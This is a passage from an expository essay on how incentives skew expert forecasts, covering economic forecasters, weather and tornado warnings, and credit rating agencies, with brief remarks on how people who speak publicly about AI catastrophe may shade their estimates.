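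Evaluators made mistakes too. They should have treated a wrong "blue" report more leniently when eight cores were blue, because lying was more common then and a wrong report was weaker evidence of which urn the ball came from. Given how reporters actually behaved, evaluators should have put the chance of the informative urn at 44%, but their average estimate was 30%.

The researchers also ran sessions in which a computer played the evaluator and always believed the report. Truthful plans became 17 percentage points more common when six cores were blue, and no more common when eight were. When the computer instead started out agnostic and learned from experience how far to trust reporters, people behaved as they had with human evaluators. Experts therefore seem to be honest only when the public is uncertain about the question and trusts them. Public argument about AI catastrophe has too little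 of that trust, with each side accusing the other of acting out of self-interest.

### What the errors show

Once outcomes are known, we can use a forecaster's errors to tell which way her forecasts lean. Honest forecasts are uncorrelated with their errors (the forecast minus the outcome), because an honest forecaster would have lowered her high forecasts if they tended to be too high. When her survey points to 10%, exports rise by 5% on average, so the contest forecast of 6.2% is too high and the shaded forecast of 2.5% is too low.

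| Forecaster's aim | Weight on private signal | Forecast when the survey points to 10% | Correlation between forecast and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 5.0% | none |
| To look well informed, to clients who take forecasts at face value | 0.25 | 2.5% | negative |
| To win a contest | 0.62 | 6.2% | positive |

The test misses the effect of reputation when clients expect shading and forecasters can therefore only say "up" or "down". Their forecasts are then uncorrelated with their errors again and look honest, although they are much less informative.

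Honest forecasts always vary less than outcomes, because nobody can foresee everything. Ottaviani and Sørensen also warn against treating this smaller variation as evidence of herding, a mistake common in the press.

Marinovic and colleagues analysed 1,318 forecasts of annual US economic growth that *Business Week* collected between 1972 and 2004. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.41 with their errors, a sign of exaggeration. Forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, about twice the 0.13 expected from honest forecasting. The contest formula gives 0.32 for the same data, so the economists behaved much more like contestants than like people guarding their reputations. But the researchers point out that overconfident forecasters would produce the same pattern even if they sincerely reported their beliefs.

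*Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) offers some evidence that the distortion is strategic. It examines the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly survey of about 40 professional forecasters. They reacted too much to their own information and too little to public information, such as the previous quarter's average forecast. Overconfidence in their own models could also explain this. But the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which it publishes only after five years, showed neither error. The Fed's staff have no need to stand out, although they may just be better at judging their own information.

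Exaggeration can make the average forecast more precise. When every forecaster leans too heavily on private information, their individual errors largely cancel out in the average, which then relies less on the public information they all share. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that the average forecast is 30% to 100% more precise than an average of honest beliefs would be. Exaggeration also makes forecasters seem to disagree more than they do, since the spread of their true beliefs is 20% to 80% smaller than the survey suggests.

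An anonymous poll of experts doesn't necessarily reveal their private beliefs. The Philadelphia survey doesn't publish the forecasters' names, which should free them from both motives, but many seem to submit the same numbers they have already published elsewhere. Marinovic and colleagues found even more disagreement in this survey than in *Business Week*'s, where the names were public.

Studies of stock analysts disagree about whether their forecasts are too close to the consensus or too far from it. In *Who herds?*, Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) tested for this using the fact that an honest forecast should turn out too high about half the time, whether it is above or below the consensus. They found that analysts moved too far from the consensus. By contrast, *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* uses mergers between brokerage houses as a natural experiment and reports strong evidence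 of herding.

Forecasters' jobs seem to affect how far they depart from the consensus. Analysts herd more after they change employers, according to *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026). In *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, Mitchell and Pearce found signs that independent economists on the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel made more radical predictions than those at financial institutions. Independents may have more to gain from publicity and less reason to worry about embarrassing an employer.

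### When the audience never sees the outcome

In all of these models, the audience eventually learns the truth, which limits the distortion. In the laboratory game, suppose the evaluator believed every report but never saw the core. With eight blue cores in each urn, a blue shell would mean a 62% chance that the ball came from the informative urn, and an orange shell only 29%. With six blue cores, the figures would be 55% and 44%. Every self-interested reporter would therefore say "blue" in both cases, even though with six blue cores honesty was the better strategy when the evaluator saw the core. An evaluator who realised this would learn nothing from a report of "blue". Marinovic and colleagues draw the same conclusion for numerical forecasts. If outcomes were never revealed, forecasters who cared only about their reputation would repeat what the public already believed.

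Clients who can't check a forecast against events may check it against other forecasts. Suppose the economist's clients judge her by how close she comes to the average of her colleagues. She thinks exports will rise by 5%, but if her colleagues forecast honestly and each give half weight to a private survey, she expects their average to be only 2.5%, so she says 2.5%. Her colleagues reason in the same way, which lowers the average, and everyone lowers their forecasts again. They end up agreeing on the public's forecast of no change, even if most of their surveys point to a rise.

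Forecasters who know how good their information is may do the opposite. Prendergast and Stole found that such managers exaggerate when the market judges them only by their decisions and never learns whether they were right, because a bold decision suggests good information. In that situation, forecasters will cluster if their audience takes distance from the consensus as a sign of ignorance, and spread out if it takes that distance as a sign of insight.

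Nobody has seen the outcome of a forecast about AI catastrophe, and speakers face audiences with very different expectations. A safety researcher would shade a forecast upwards among colleagues who think disaster quite likely, and downwards for a newspaper whose readers think it absurd. Coxon's claim that AI insiders sound milder in the press than in private fits this pattern, but it would also fit ordinary caution about lawyers and shareholders. It doesn't show which version is closer to what they believe, because they may be shading both times. Statements that go against the audience's expectations are better evidence of what the speaker believes, such as doubts about catastrophe that a researcher voices to worried colleagues, or fear that an executive expresses to sceptical investors.

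## Weather forecasts and the unequal cost of errors

Forecasters who care only about serving their audience, and not about their own reputation, can still skew their predictions in one direction if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Weather forecasting is a good place to study this because forecasters publish millions of predictions that can soon be checked against the weather.

### The best forecast when errors cost different amounts

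Suppose a hydrologist must tell a town how high its river will rise after a storm, and the town will pile sandbags to exactly the height she names. Every 10 centimetres of unneeded wall wastes $1,000, and every 10 centimetres by which the river tops the wall causes $4,000 of damage. She thinks a peak of 3 metres is most likely, and her uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a metre.

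If she names 3 metres, the wall will be too low for the town's own good. The next 10 centimetres of sandbags have roughly an even chance of saving $4,000 and an even chance of wasting $1,000. More sandbags remain worthwhile until the river is four times as likely to stay below the top of the wall as to go over it. That happens at 3.42 metres, the 80th percentile of her forecast, which is the height she gives the river an 80% chance of staying under. (Statisticians also call a percentile a quantile.) When costs grow in proportion to the size of the error, the general rule is:

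best percentile = L / (L + C)

L is the cost of each centimetre by which the forecast is too low, and C is the cost of each centimetre by which it is too high. If flood damage cost 999 times as much per centimetre as wasted sandbags, she should forecast the 99.9th percentile, about 4.55 metres.

She is being honest if she advises the town to build to 3.42 metres, because she believes it should. Telling the town that she expects the river to reach 3.42 metres would be strategic distortion, even if she means well.

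### Working out a forecaster's costs from past errors

The hydrologist's forecasts will be too high four times in five. In their test of stock analysts, Bernhardt and colleagues assumed that honest forecasts are too high about half the time, so she would fail by that standard.

In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005) worked backwards from a record of forecasts to the costs that would make those forecasts rational, even when nobody outside can see the forecaster's model. If costs are proportional to the size of the error, L/C is the number of forecasts that were too high divided by the number that were too low. If 75 of a hydrologist's last 100 forecasts were too high, she has acted as if a centimetre too low cost three times as much as a centimetre too high. With only a hundred forecasts, the true ratio could easily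 be anywhere from 2 to 5.

A bigger difficulty is that a hydrologist with equal costs who sincerely overestimates rivers would leave the same record. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2005), by the same three economists, showed that standard tests of rationality have little power to tell an irrational forecaster from one with unequal costs. It helps to check whether the lean is steady. If her forecasts are too high 75% of the time after both wet and dry months, a fixed cost ratio could explain it. If they are too high 90% of the time after wet months and 60% after dry ones, she is probably overreacting to wet ground, unless her costs change with the season. But a steady error of belief could also produce a steady lean, so the calculation shows only the costs she acts as if she had.

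### When to issue a warning

Many warnings are all or nothing. Suppose the town must decide whether to evacuate its riverside streets. Let p be the hydrologist's probability of a flood, C the cost of a false alarm, and L what the town loses by missing a flood, over and above the price of a timely evacuation. The expected cost of warning is (1 − p) × C, and the expected cost of silence is p × L. She should warn when silence would cost more, which works out as:

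warn if p > C / (C + L)

If a missed flood costs four times as much as a false alarm, a warning is justified when the probability of a flood exceeds 1/5, or 20%. If it costs 999 times as much, the threshold is 1/1,000, or 0.1%.

How much weight a warning deserves depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose her estimates are accurate and are distributed as follows over 1,000 days.

| Her estimate of the chance of a flood | Days | Floods on those days |
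|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 | 0 |
| 1% | 300 | 3 |
| 10% | 80 | 8 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 |

With a 20% threshold she warns on 20 days, and half of the warnings come true, but she misses 11 floods. With a 0.1% threshold she warns on 400 days and misses no floods, but only about one warning in 19 comes true. In Bayes' rule, a warning has a likelihood ratio of about 47 with the high threshold and only 2.6 with the low one.

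Her beliefs are the same in both cases. Lowering the threshold prevents 11 missed floods but adds 369 false alarms, which is well worth it if a missed flood is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is only four times as bad.

If a townsman knows that the forecaster warns whenever the chance of a flood is above 0.1%, he can't tell from a warning whether the chance is 1% or 50%. He learns a lot from her silence, though, because no floods came on days when she gave no warning.

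If a forecaster publishes the probability itself, people can compare it with their own thresholds for acting, as Roulston and Smith argued in 2004. A resident with a basement full of paintings may have a lower threshold than his neighbour. A forecaster who gives only a yes-or-no forecast has to assume how much people mind false alarms.

People who warn about AI may have a very low threshold for speaking up. Someone who thinks missing a catastrophe would be 999 times as bad as a false alarm should speak up once the probability of catastrophe reaches 0.1%. That person may have the same beliefs about the risk as a colleague who says nothing. Hubinger's post was more useful than a bare warning because it included a number.

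### Where the wet bias appears

American television forecasters have a reputation for a "wet bias", meaning that they overstate the chance of rain. The usual explanation is that a viewer who gets soaked on a day with a 5% chance of rain blames the forecaster, while one who carries an umbrella for nothing hardly notices. This difference would not justify the bias, because a farmer cutting hay and a commuter choosing a coat lose different amounts by getting wet, and each can allow for that only if the probability is accurate.

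Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, tested whether the reputation held for the best-known private forecaster in the United States. Every day from November 2004 to January 2006, they recorded the company's online rain forecasts for 42 American towns and cities, for the same day and up to nine days ahead. They compared the 169,163 forecasts with hourly rainfall records from nearby weather stations.

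The same-day forecasts showed the wet bias. They averaged 23.2%, but rain fell 18.0% of the time, a mean error of about 5 percentage points. The error was 9 points in the warm half of the year and 3 in the cool half. Most of it came from low probabilities. The Weather Channel's most common same-day forecast was a 20% chance of rain, and rain followed only 5.5% of the time. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

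Bickel and Kim attributed the error at the low end to software rather than to the forecasters' incentives. The meteorologists set probabilities indirectly, by changing the description of the day, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". A program then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that fit the new description. Any probability up to 29% counted as a dry day, so the program seems to have treated 5% and 25% as nearly the same. This explanation is plausible, but Bickel and Kim didn't test it against the possibility that forecasters were protecting themselves from angry viewers, and the figures fit both.

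Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, using almost 13 million forecasts for 734 weather stations from November 2008 to October 2010. They added the National Weather Service, the government's forecaster, and CustomWeather, a company that sells forecasts to other businesses. The table shows the mean error (the average forecast minus the frequency of rain) in percentage points. A plus sign means the forecasts overstated the chance of rain.

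| Forecaster | 1 day ahead | 3 days | 7 days | 8 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Weather Channel, 2004–06 | +3.4 | +3.1 | −1.5 | +5.2 |
| The Weather Channel, 2008–10, cool season | +3.2 | −2.0 | −5.0 | +2.3 |
| The Weather Channel, 2008–10, warm season | +0.6 | −2.6 | −4.3 | +2.8 |
| National Weather Service, cool season | −1.7 | −5.0 | | |
| National Weather Service, warm season | −3.0 | −6.0 | | |
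| CustomWeather, cool season | −3.0 | −0.8 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| CustomWeather, warm season | −6.4 | −1.7 | −4.2 | −3.9 |

The National Weather Service forecast too little rain at every range. Part of the shortfall may come from the researchers treating every blank on the Service's website as 0%, when the Service usually left the space blank for a 10% chance of rain too. Rounding also contributed, since a forecast of 40% seems to have covered everything from 40% to 50%. Adding five percentage points to the Service's middle probabilities for the next day would have made them more accurate.

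The table doesn't support a simple split in which commercial forecasters exaggerate rain and public ones don't. CustomWeather is a business, and its forecasts were too dry at every range in both seasons. The Weather Channel's own forecasts were too dry from three to seven days ahead. They were too wet again at eight and nine days, but its meteorologists rarely changed forecasts more than six days ahead, so that error came from a computer, not from forecasters worried about how viewers would react. The company's bias toward rain at low probabilities did persist. *Comparing NWS POP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel and Floehr, 2010), a conference paper that drew on almost 16 million forecasts, again found The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts too wet below 30% and fairly well calibrated above it. Guessing the direction of the error from the company's motives alone would have been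 right for some of its forecasts and wrong for others.

The Weather Channel deliberately avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it believed people would take 50% as an admission of ignorance. But a 50% chance is very informative in a country where it rains on about one day in five, and avoiding it made the forecasts worse. At eight days ahead, the company's most common forecast was 60%.

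### What false alarms do to the people who hear them

A forecaster with a low threshold accepts many false alarms, and the threshold rule counts each one as a fixed loss, such as an evening wasted in the cellar. But people who hear too many false alarms may stop responding, so each one can also make later warnings less effective.

In the river example, the 0.1% threshold produced 400 warnings and caught all 21 floods. If the false alarms led half of the residents to ignore the forecaster, the harm would be about the same as if she had missed half of the floods. The town would be no better protected than if she had used a 20% threshold and everyone had always listened. The evidence conflicts on whether false alarms make people stop listening.

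About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. If forecasters judge the odds correctly, they see about a 25% chance of a tornado when they issue an average warning, and a lower chance when they issue the most doubtful ones. So the National Weather Service acts as if missing a tornado is more than three times as bad as issuing a false alarm.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared the casualties of American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in this share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The effect was about as large as that of the time between a warning and the tornado, so Simmons and Sutter doubted that the National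 Weather Service could save lives by detecting more tornadoes if that also meant more false alarms. The study did not observe whether people ignored warnings.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and others telephoned households soon after 17 severe-weather events between 2008 and 2010 and asked 804 people what they had done. Where the county's false-alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a person had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. People didn't seem to know that their warnings were unreliable. Almost two-thirds rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10, although the official ratio in most of the counties was above 50%, and their ratings did not predict what they did. Only 11% of the households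 that the researchers tried to reach took part, and the researchers advise significant caution about the result.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in a 2016 online survey of about 4,000 adults in the south-eastern United States, including many who lived in mobile homes, where tornadoes are deadliest. Respondents guessed that 39% of their local tornado warnings were false, but the real average for their counties was about 87%. The real ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning, and those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had. Asked how they would respond after a false alarm, 44% agreed that they would be more critical of the next warning, but 58% said they would be more likely to listen to it and follow directions. Relief and gratitude rose most when a warning turned out to be false,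 and people were no angrier than they had been during the warning.

The surveys against a cry-wolf effect asked about remembered or imagined behaviour, and people may have described themselves too favourably. Trainor and colleagues asked about a storm from the past few weeks, and Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, so their evidence for the effect deserves more weight. But areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways neither team measured, and the size of the effect remains uncertain.

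There is less evidence of this for hurricanes. Trainor and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Dow and Cutter that found no effect of false alarms on evacuation. This may be because people can watch a hurricane approach for days and check the warning against the news, whereas a tornado leaves them minutes. However, WKMG's *Hurricane fatigue* (2026) reports that some Florida residents have become less responsive after years of urgent warnings. The magazine Nautilus reports something similar from Carnation, Washington, where an evacuation siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident said that next time she would wait to find out whether the alarm was real. These anecdotes don't show how common the reaction is.

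According to Lim and colleagues, Ripberger and others (2015) found that missed tornadoes, like false alarms, lowered people's trust in the National Weather Service and their intention to respond next time. The Service therefore can't protect its credibility just by warning less. Since 2012 it has put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms, and the share of warnings that are false has fallen, but so have the share of tornadoes it detects and the time it gives people to take cover. In 2017, the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* discussed whether this change might save lives overall. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit.

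People also care why an alarm was false. When Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to define "false alarm", 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, while 35% described a warning given for no good reason, with a few in this second group mentioning lies. A forecaster with a low threshold for warning will issue many false alarms of the reasonable kind, but if she has never explained her threshold, her audience may blame them on carelessness or dishonesty.

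### Correcting a bias from a track record

The Weather Channel's forecasts of a low chance of rain were badly wrong in 2004–06 but easy to correct. A user can recalibrate them by grouping past forecasts by the stated probability, counting how often it rained in each group, and replacing the stated probability with the observed frequency. A same-day "20%" becomes 5.5%, while a same-day "60%" can stay as it is. This works whether the error came from software, a fear of angry viewers or an honest misjudgment, so the user doesn't need to know the forecaster's motives. Bickel and colleagues note that few users would know how to recalibrate forecasts unaided, and offer their own results for them to use.

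Forecasts can be recalibrated because there are many of them and it is clear within hours whether rain fell. Bickel and Kim had 4,930 same-day forecasts of 20%. If those had been independent, the observed rain frequency of 5.5% would be accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points either way. Neighbouring towns often have the same weather, so the true margin is somewhat wider.

People can use a forecaster's track record to correct a bias, but it can't supply information the forecaster never had. When The Weather Channel forecast nine days ahead, rain fell between 12% and 32% of the time, whatever probability the forecast gave. Recalibrated forecasts would therefore all stay within that range, with no confident forecasts of 0% or 60%.

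Lack of information usually does more harm than bias. Bickel and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasters lost through miscalibration and how much they gained by telling wet days from dry ones. At short range, the gain was about ten times the loss. The National Weather Service's forecasts underestimated the chance of precipitation but were still more accurate overall than The Weather Channel's.

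The bias also has to stay stable for a correction to work. In 2004–06 The Weather Channel's forecasts for three days ahead were about 3 points too wet, but by 2008–10 they were 2 to 3 points too dry. Anyone still applying the old correction would have made the later forecasts worse. Weather forecasts can be checked often enough for users to notice such a change within a season or so.

Checking warnings about rare events takes far longer records. Suppose a hydrologist with a 0.1% threshold has issued 100 warnings and no flood has followed. We would expect that if the average chance of a flood when she warns were 0.2%, but it would also happen more than a third of the time if the chance were 1%. The town would need about 300 warnings without a flood to be 95% confident that the chance was below 1%. Towns with a century of river records can do this check, but nobody can do it for human extinction.

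## Credit ratings paid for by the rated

Credit rating agencies also forecast rare and costly events, and the companies they rate usually pay them. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts in full and on time. The three large agencies, Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch, express this opinion as a grade. S&P's scale runs from AAA down to D, which means the borrower has already defaulted. Grades of BBB− and above are investment grade, and lower grades are speculative, or "junk". Each step on the scale, such as from A to A−, is called a notch.

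S&P describes an AAA borrower's capacity to pay as "extremely strong" and a BBB borrower's protection as adequate, but attaches no percentages to these descriptions. An investor can estimate the probability of default for each grade by counting how often past bonds with that grade defaulted, much as a user of The Weather Channel's forecasts could recalibrate a "20%". This works only while the agencies' standards stay the same. If they quietly become more generous, past default rates make new bonds look safer than they are.

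### Who pays, and why reputation should matter

Agencies at first sold their ratings to investors, but subscribers could easily pass a rating on. In the early 1970s, at about the time cheap photocopying spread, the agencies began charging the issuer, the company that sells the bond. Investors now read ratings for free. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) reports that in 2008 S&P charged companies up to 4.25 basis points (0.0425%) of the sum borrowed, with a minimum of $67,500. A $500 million bond could therefore bring in $212,500.

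Investors want accurate ratings, but issuers, who pay for the ratings, want high ones so they can borrow more cheaply. The agencies have long argued that inflating ratings would ruin their business, because issuers pay only for a grade that investors trust. In 1995 a former Moody's executive called the firm's track record "our bread and butter". This is a serious argument, and it would apply to anyone whose livelihood depends on being believed.

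### S&P's switch in 1974

Moody's began charging issuers for bond ratings in 1970, but S&P charged investors until July 1974, when it began charging issuers too. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P switched, and the gap disappeared afterwards. A change in the economy or in the quality of borrowers can't explain this, because it would have affected Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

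Jiang and colleagues put the average rise in S&P's ratings at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. The higher ratings cut the interest on the bonds by roughly 10 basis points, or $51,000 a year for an average issue in 1974 dollars. S&P became more generous only to issuers who were likely to pay higher fees or had weaker credit, and who therefore had more to gain from a better grade. A more lenient rating method adopted that year would probably have raised other ratings as well.

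The comparison doesn't show which agency was right before 1974. Moody's may have been too generous to the issuers who paid it, or S&P may have been too harsh because investors paid it. Their later agreement doesn't show that either was accurate, because by then issuers paid both.

### Competition between agencies

Many regulators hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, whose share of bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others. Where its share was one standard deviation higher, S&P's ratings of companies were higher by the equivalent of one notch for one firm in five. When they compared each firm only with itself over time, the figure was one in nine.

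Ratings also became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch's market share was low, companies with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with investment-grade ratings, compared with only 2.2 times where its share was high. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits that had given agencies a reason to protect their reputations.

However, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had already controlled for fixed differences, so the dispute is about differences that change over time. It remains uncertain whether competition inflates corporate ratings, and even Becker and Milbourn found only a modest effect on their level.

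### Adjustments to the agency's own model

The evidence is stronger for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which were central to the 2008 financial crisis. A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds, many of them backed by mortgages, that a bank divides into slices called tranches. Losses hit the lowest tranche first, so the top one can earn an AAA rating even if the pool is of poor quality. A larger AAA tranche makes the deal worth more to the seller.

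Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs from 1997 to 2007, using both one agency's published ratings and the output of its own model. In a 2009 version, they report that the AAA share of a deal was on average 12.1 percentage points larger than the model allowed, and that 84% of the agency's adjustments were upward. The deals that did worst in the model gained most. In the bottom fifth, the model allowed AAA for 42.6% of the deal, but the agency gave it to 69.4%. In the top fifth, where the model already allowed about 85%, the agency changed almost nothing.

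Griffin and Tang could not explain the analysts' adjustments by factors that might justify overruling the model, such as the experience of a CDO's manager or deal features like insurance. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's own default standard for AA. After accounting for both the adjustments and the looser default standard, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

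Published ratings can also be too high on average even when every agency is honest, because agencies make random errors and an issuer may choose to publish only the highest rating it receives. Economists call this rating shopping. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (Kronlund, 2019) found signs of it among corporate bonds, though investors allowed for the bias by demanding higher interest.

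In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found that CDO tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with only one rating. If issuers had only been shopping for the most favorable rating, the tranches with two ratings should have been safer. They also found that agencies departed further from their models in issuers' favor when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. A Moody's managing director described a similar pressure in corporate bonds in 2007, writing that the firm would "cease to be relevant" unless it won business and kept its market share.

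### When a downgrade costs the client money

The rating agencies blamed their failures in 2008 on the complexity of the products. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) therefore studies a much simpler product, bank loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. When an agency downgrades such a borrower, it may raise its own client's borrowing costs.

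In 2005, for example, banks gave Disney a $2.25 billion credit facility whose interest rate depended on its credit rating. With a rating of A+ or A, Disney paid 13 basis points above a benchmark rate, and with A− it paid 14. A downgrade from A+ to A would therefore have cost Disney nothing, while one from A to A− would have cost up to $225,000 a year. The cost of a one-notch downgrade varies between loans, and within a loan as the borrower's rating changes, so Herpfer and Maturana could compare how agencies treated the same company when a downgrade would cost it little and when it would cost it a lot.

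The study covered 1,988 loans to 510 borrowers between 2000 and 2016. In an average quarter, an agency downgraded 2.57% of borrowers. A one-standard-deviation rise in the cost of a downgrade, about 12 basis points, cut the quarterly chance of a downgrade by 0.67 percentage points, or 26%. The annual chance would fall from about 10% to a little over 7%. Among borrowers that agencies did eventually downgrade, the same rise in cost was associated with a delay of about 155 days.

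A company might agree to steep penalties for a downgrade because it doesn't expect one, which could produce the same pattern even if the agencies were honest. But the effect persisted when Herpfer and Maturana left out the first two years of each loan, after which any inside knowledge should have become public. It was larger, at 1.43 points, when they compared different quarters of the same loan, whose terms the two sides had already fixed.

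The agencies were also most reluctant to downgrade when their own rating affected the borrower's interest rate. If S&P and Moody's disagree, the better rating usually sets the rate, so a downgrade by the agency with the lower rating costs the borrower nothing. S&P was reluctant to downgrade when its rating set the interest rate, but showed no significant reluctance otherwise. Agencies were more lenient with borrowers that had taken out more loans in the previous four years, and so were likely to bring in more fees. Where a loan's interest depended on accounting ratios instead of ratings, steeper penalties did not make downgrades less likely.

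Another possibility is that borrowers for whom a downgrade would be costly were better at hiding bad news. Herpfer and Maturana tested this with the collapse of commodity prices in 2014 and 2015, which oil and mining companies could hardly conceal. Downgrades in those industries still went mainly to borrowers for whom a downgrade cost little.

The most sympathetic explanation is that agencies fear causing the failures they predict. A downgrade raises a company's interest bill and may cut off its credit, which makes default more likely. For this reason, Moody's has said that it tries particularly hard to avoid negative predictions that turn out to be wrong, although both agencies' rules tell analysts not to withhold a downgrade because of its effects. If this fear were the main cause, agencies should have been most reluctant to downgrade companies just above the junk boundary, where a downgrade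 does the most damage, but they were not significantly more reluctant there.

These tests are strong evidence that agencies protect paying clients. There is weaker evidence that this made their ratings less accurate. Among companies with the same rating, those facing costlier downgrades looked closer to default on a standard measure, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the test.

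### Who sees through it

The banks that make these loans seem to expect agencies to be slow to trigger the downgrade penalties, and to charge for it. Herpfer and Maturana found that loans with penalties one standard deviation steeper carried about 4 basis points more interest at the start, against an average of 116. A steep penalty protects the lender, so a borrower that accepts one should otherwise get a lower rate.

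Later buyers, such as mutual funds, seem to have charged less. Loans with costly downgrades first traded at a discount of about 1.3% to the others, but the discount began to shrink about a year after the bank made the loan, and some three years later buyers were paying about 2% more for them. Banks were also more likely to sell these loans and sold them sooner, after about 200 days, compared with 470 for the third of loans with the least costly downgrades. These comparisons rest on only 75 loans with price records, so they are suggestive at best. If they are right, the banks, which were best placed to object to soft ratings, had little reason to, since they could sell the loans.

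Punishment did not visibly change the agencies' behaviour. In February 2015, S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle US government claims about its pre-crisis ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found no weakening afterwards of the link between a client's costs and its chance of a downgrade. Their data end in December 2016, less than two years after that settlement and before Moody's agreed to pay $864 million in January 2017. But the data show much the same pattern in every period from 2001, including the years just after the crisis, when the threat of lawsuits was fresh.

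### When reputation fails to discipline

The agencies' reputations didn't restrain them, partly because defaults are rare and investors therefore learn slowly. Suppose that 1% of the bonds an honest agency gives a certain grade default within three years, compared with 2% for an agency that inflates its ratings. Investors think there is a 10% chance that a particular agency inflates. They watch 100 of its bonds with that grade for three years, and two default. That result is only about 1.5 times as likely if the agency inflates as if it is honest, so their suspicion rises from 10% to 14%. They would need something like 1,000 bonds and 20 defaults to become 85% sure. Many corporate bonds also don't mature for ten or twenty years, by which time the analysts who rated them may have left.

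An agency's incentive to rate honestly also depends on the size of the fee. Suppose each inflated rating carries a 2% chance that investors will catch the agency, which would then lose $30 million of future business. The expected loss is $600,000, so inflating a rating to earn a $1 million fee is profitable. If the chance were 5%, the expected loss would be $1.5 million, and the agency would do better to be honest unless the fee were higher, say $2 million.

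Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, reached a similar conclusion with a formal model. Reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than complex products. Once complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates its ratings when its reputation is good enough. A trusted agency has less to fear from each failure, because investors who were 99% sure of its honesty before the two defaults would still be more than 98% sure after them.

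*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models a market in which some investors take ratings at face value, as some buyers of shares do with analysts' advice. In the 2009 version, Bolton and colleagues found that agencies inflate ratings more when there are more such investors or when the agencies expect less damage to their reputation. Both conditions are likely in a boom, when few borrowers default and almost every rating looks right. Reputation therefore restrains agencies least when risks are building up unseen.

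### Agencies that investors pay

Charging investors again would remove the issuer's influence, but investors also have a stake in the ratings. Egan-Jones, a smaller American agency, charges investors. In January 2013 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, sanctioned it for falsely stating that it didn't know whether clients were betting on or against particular securities. In at least three cases, the agency's founder and main analyst had learned of a client's position.

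In *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Tang, Peytcheva and Li describe an experiment testing whether such knowledge matters. They gave business students a rating model's output and told them about an important client's investments. The students rated a company higher if the client would gain from its success and lower if the client had bet against it. The bias was smaller when they knew that the company's other investors were sophisticated. Students are not professional analysts, but the experiment isolates the effect of the client's interests in a way that market data can't.

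*Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found a different bias in Egan-Jones's ratings from 2013 to 2015. Unlike Moody's, Egan-Jones gave better ratings to bonds that paid more interest than otherwise similar ones, especially near the junk boundary. American insurers must hold $1.30 of capital for every $100 of bonds rated just above that boundary and $4.60 for those just below it, so they benefit when risky, high-interest bonds get good ratings. Here the investors themselves wanted generous ratings, which weakened the regulator's capital requirements. But Fazeli also cites earlier research in which Egan-Jones responded faster than Moody's to economic changes and treated good and bad news more evenly.

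Harsh ratings can be self-interested too. Agencies sometimes rate companies that haven't paid them, and Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013) showed in a model that an agency can benefit from making these unsolicited ratings unfavourable. A low rating punishes the company for not paying, which lets the agency charge others more, and it persuades investors that the agency is tough.

### Same object, different payer

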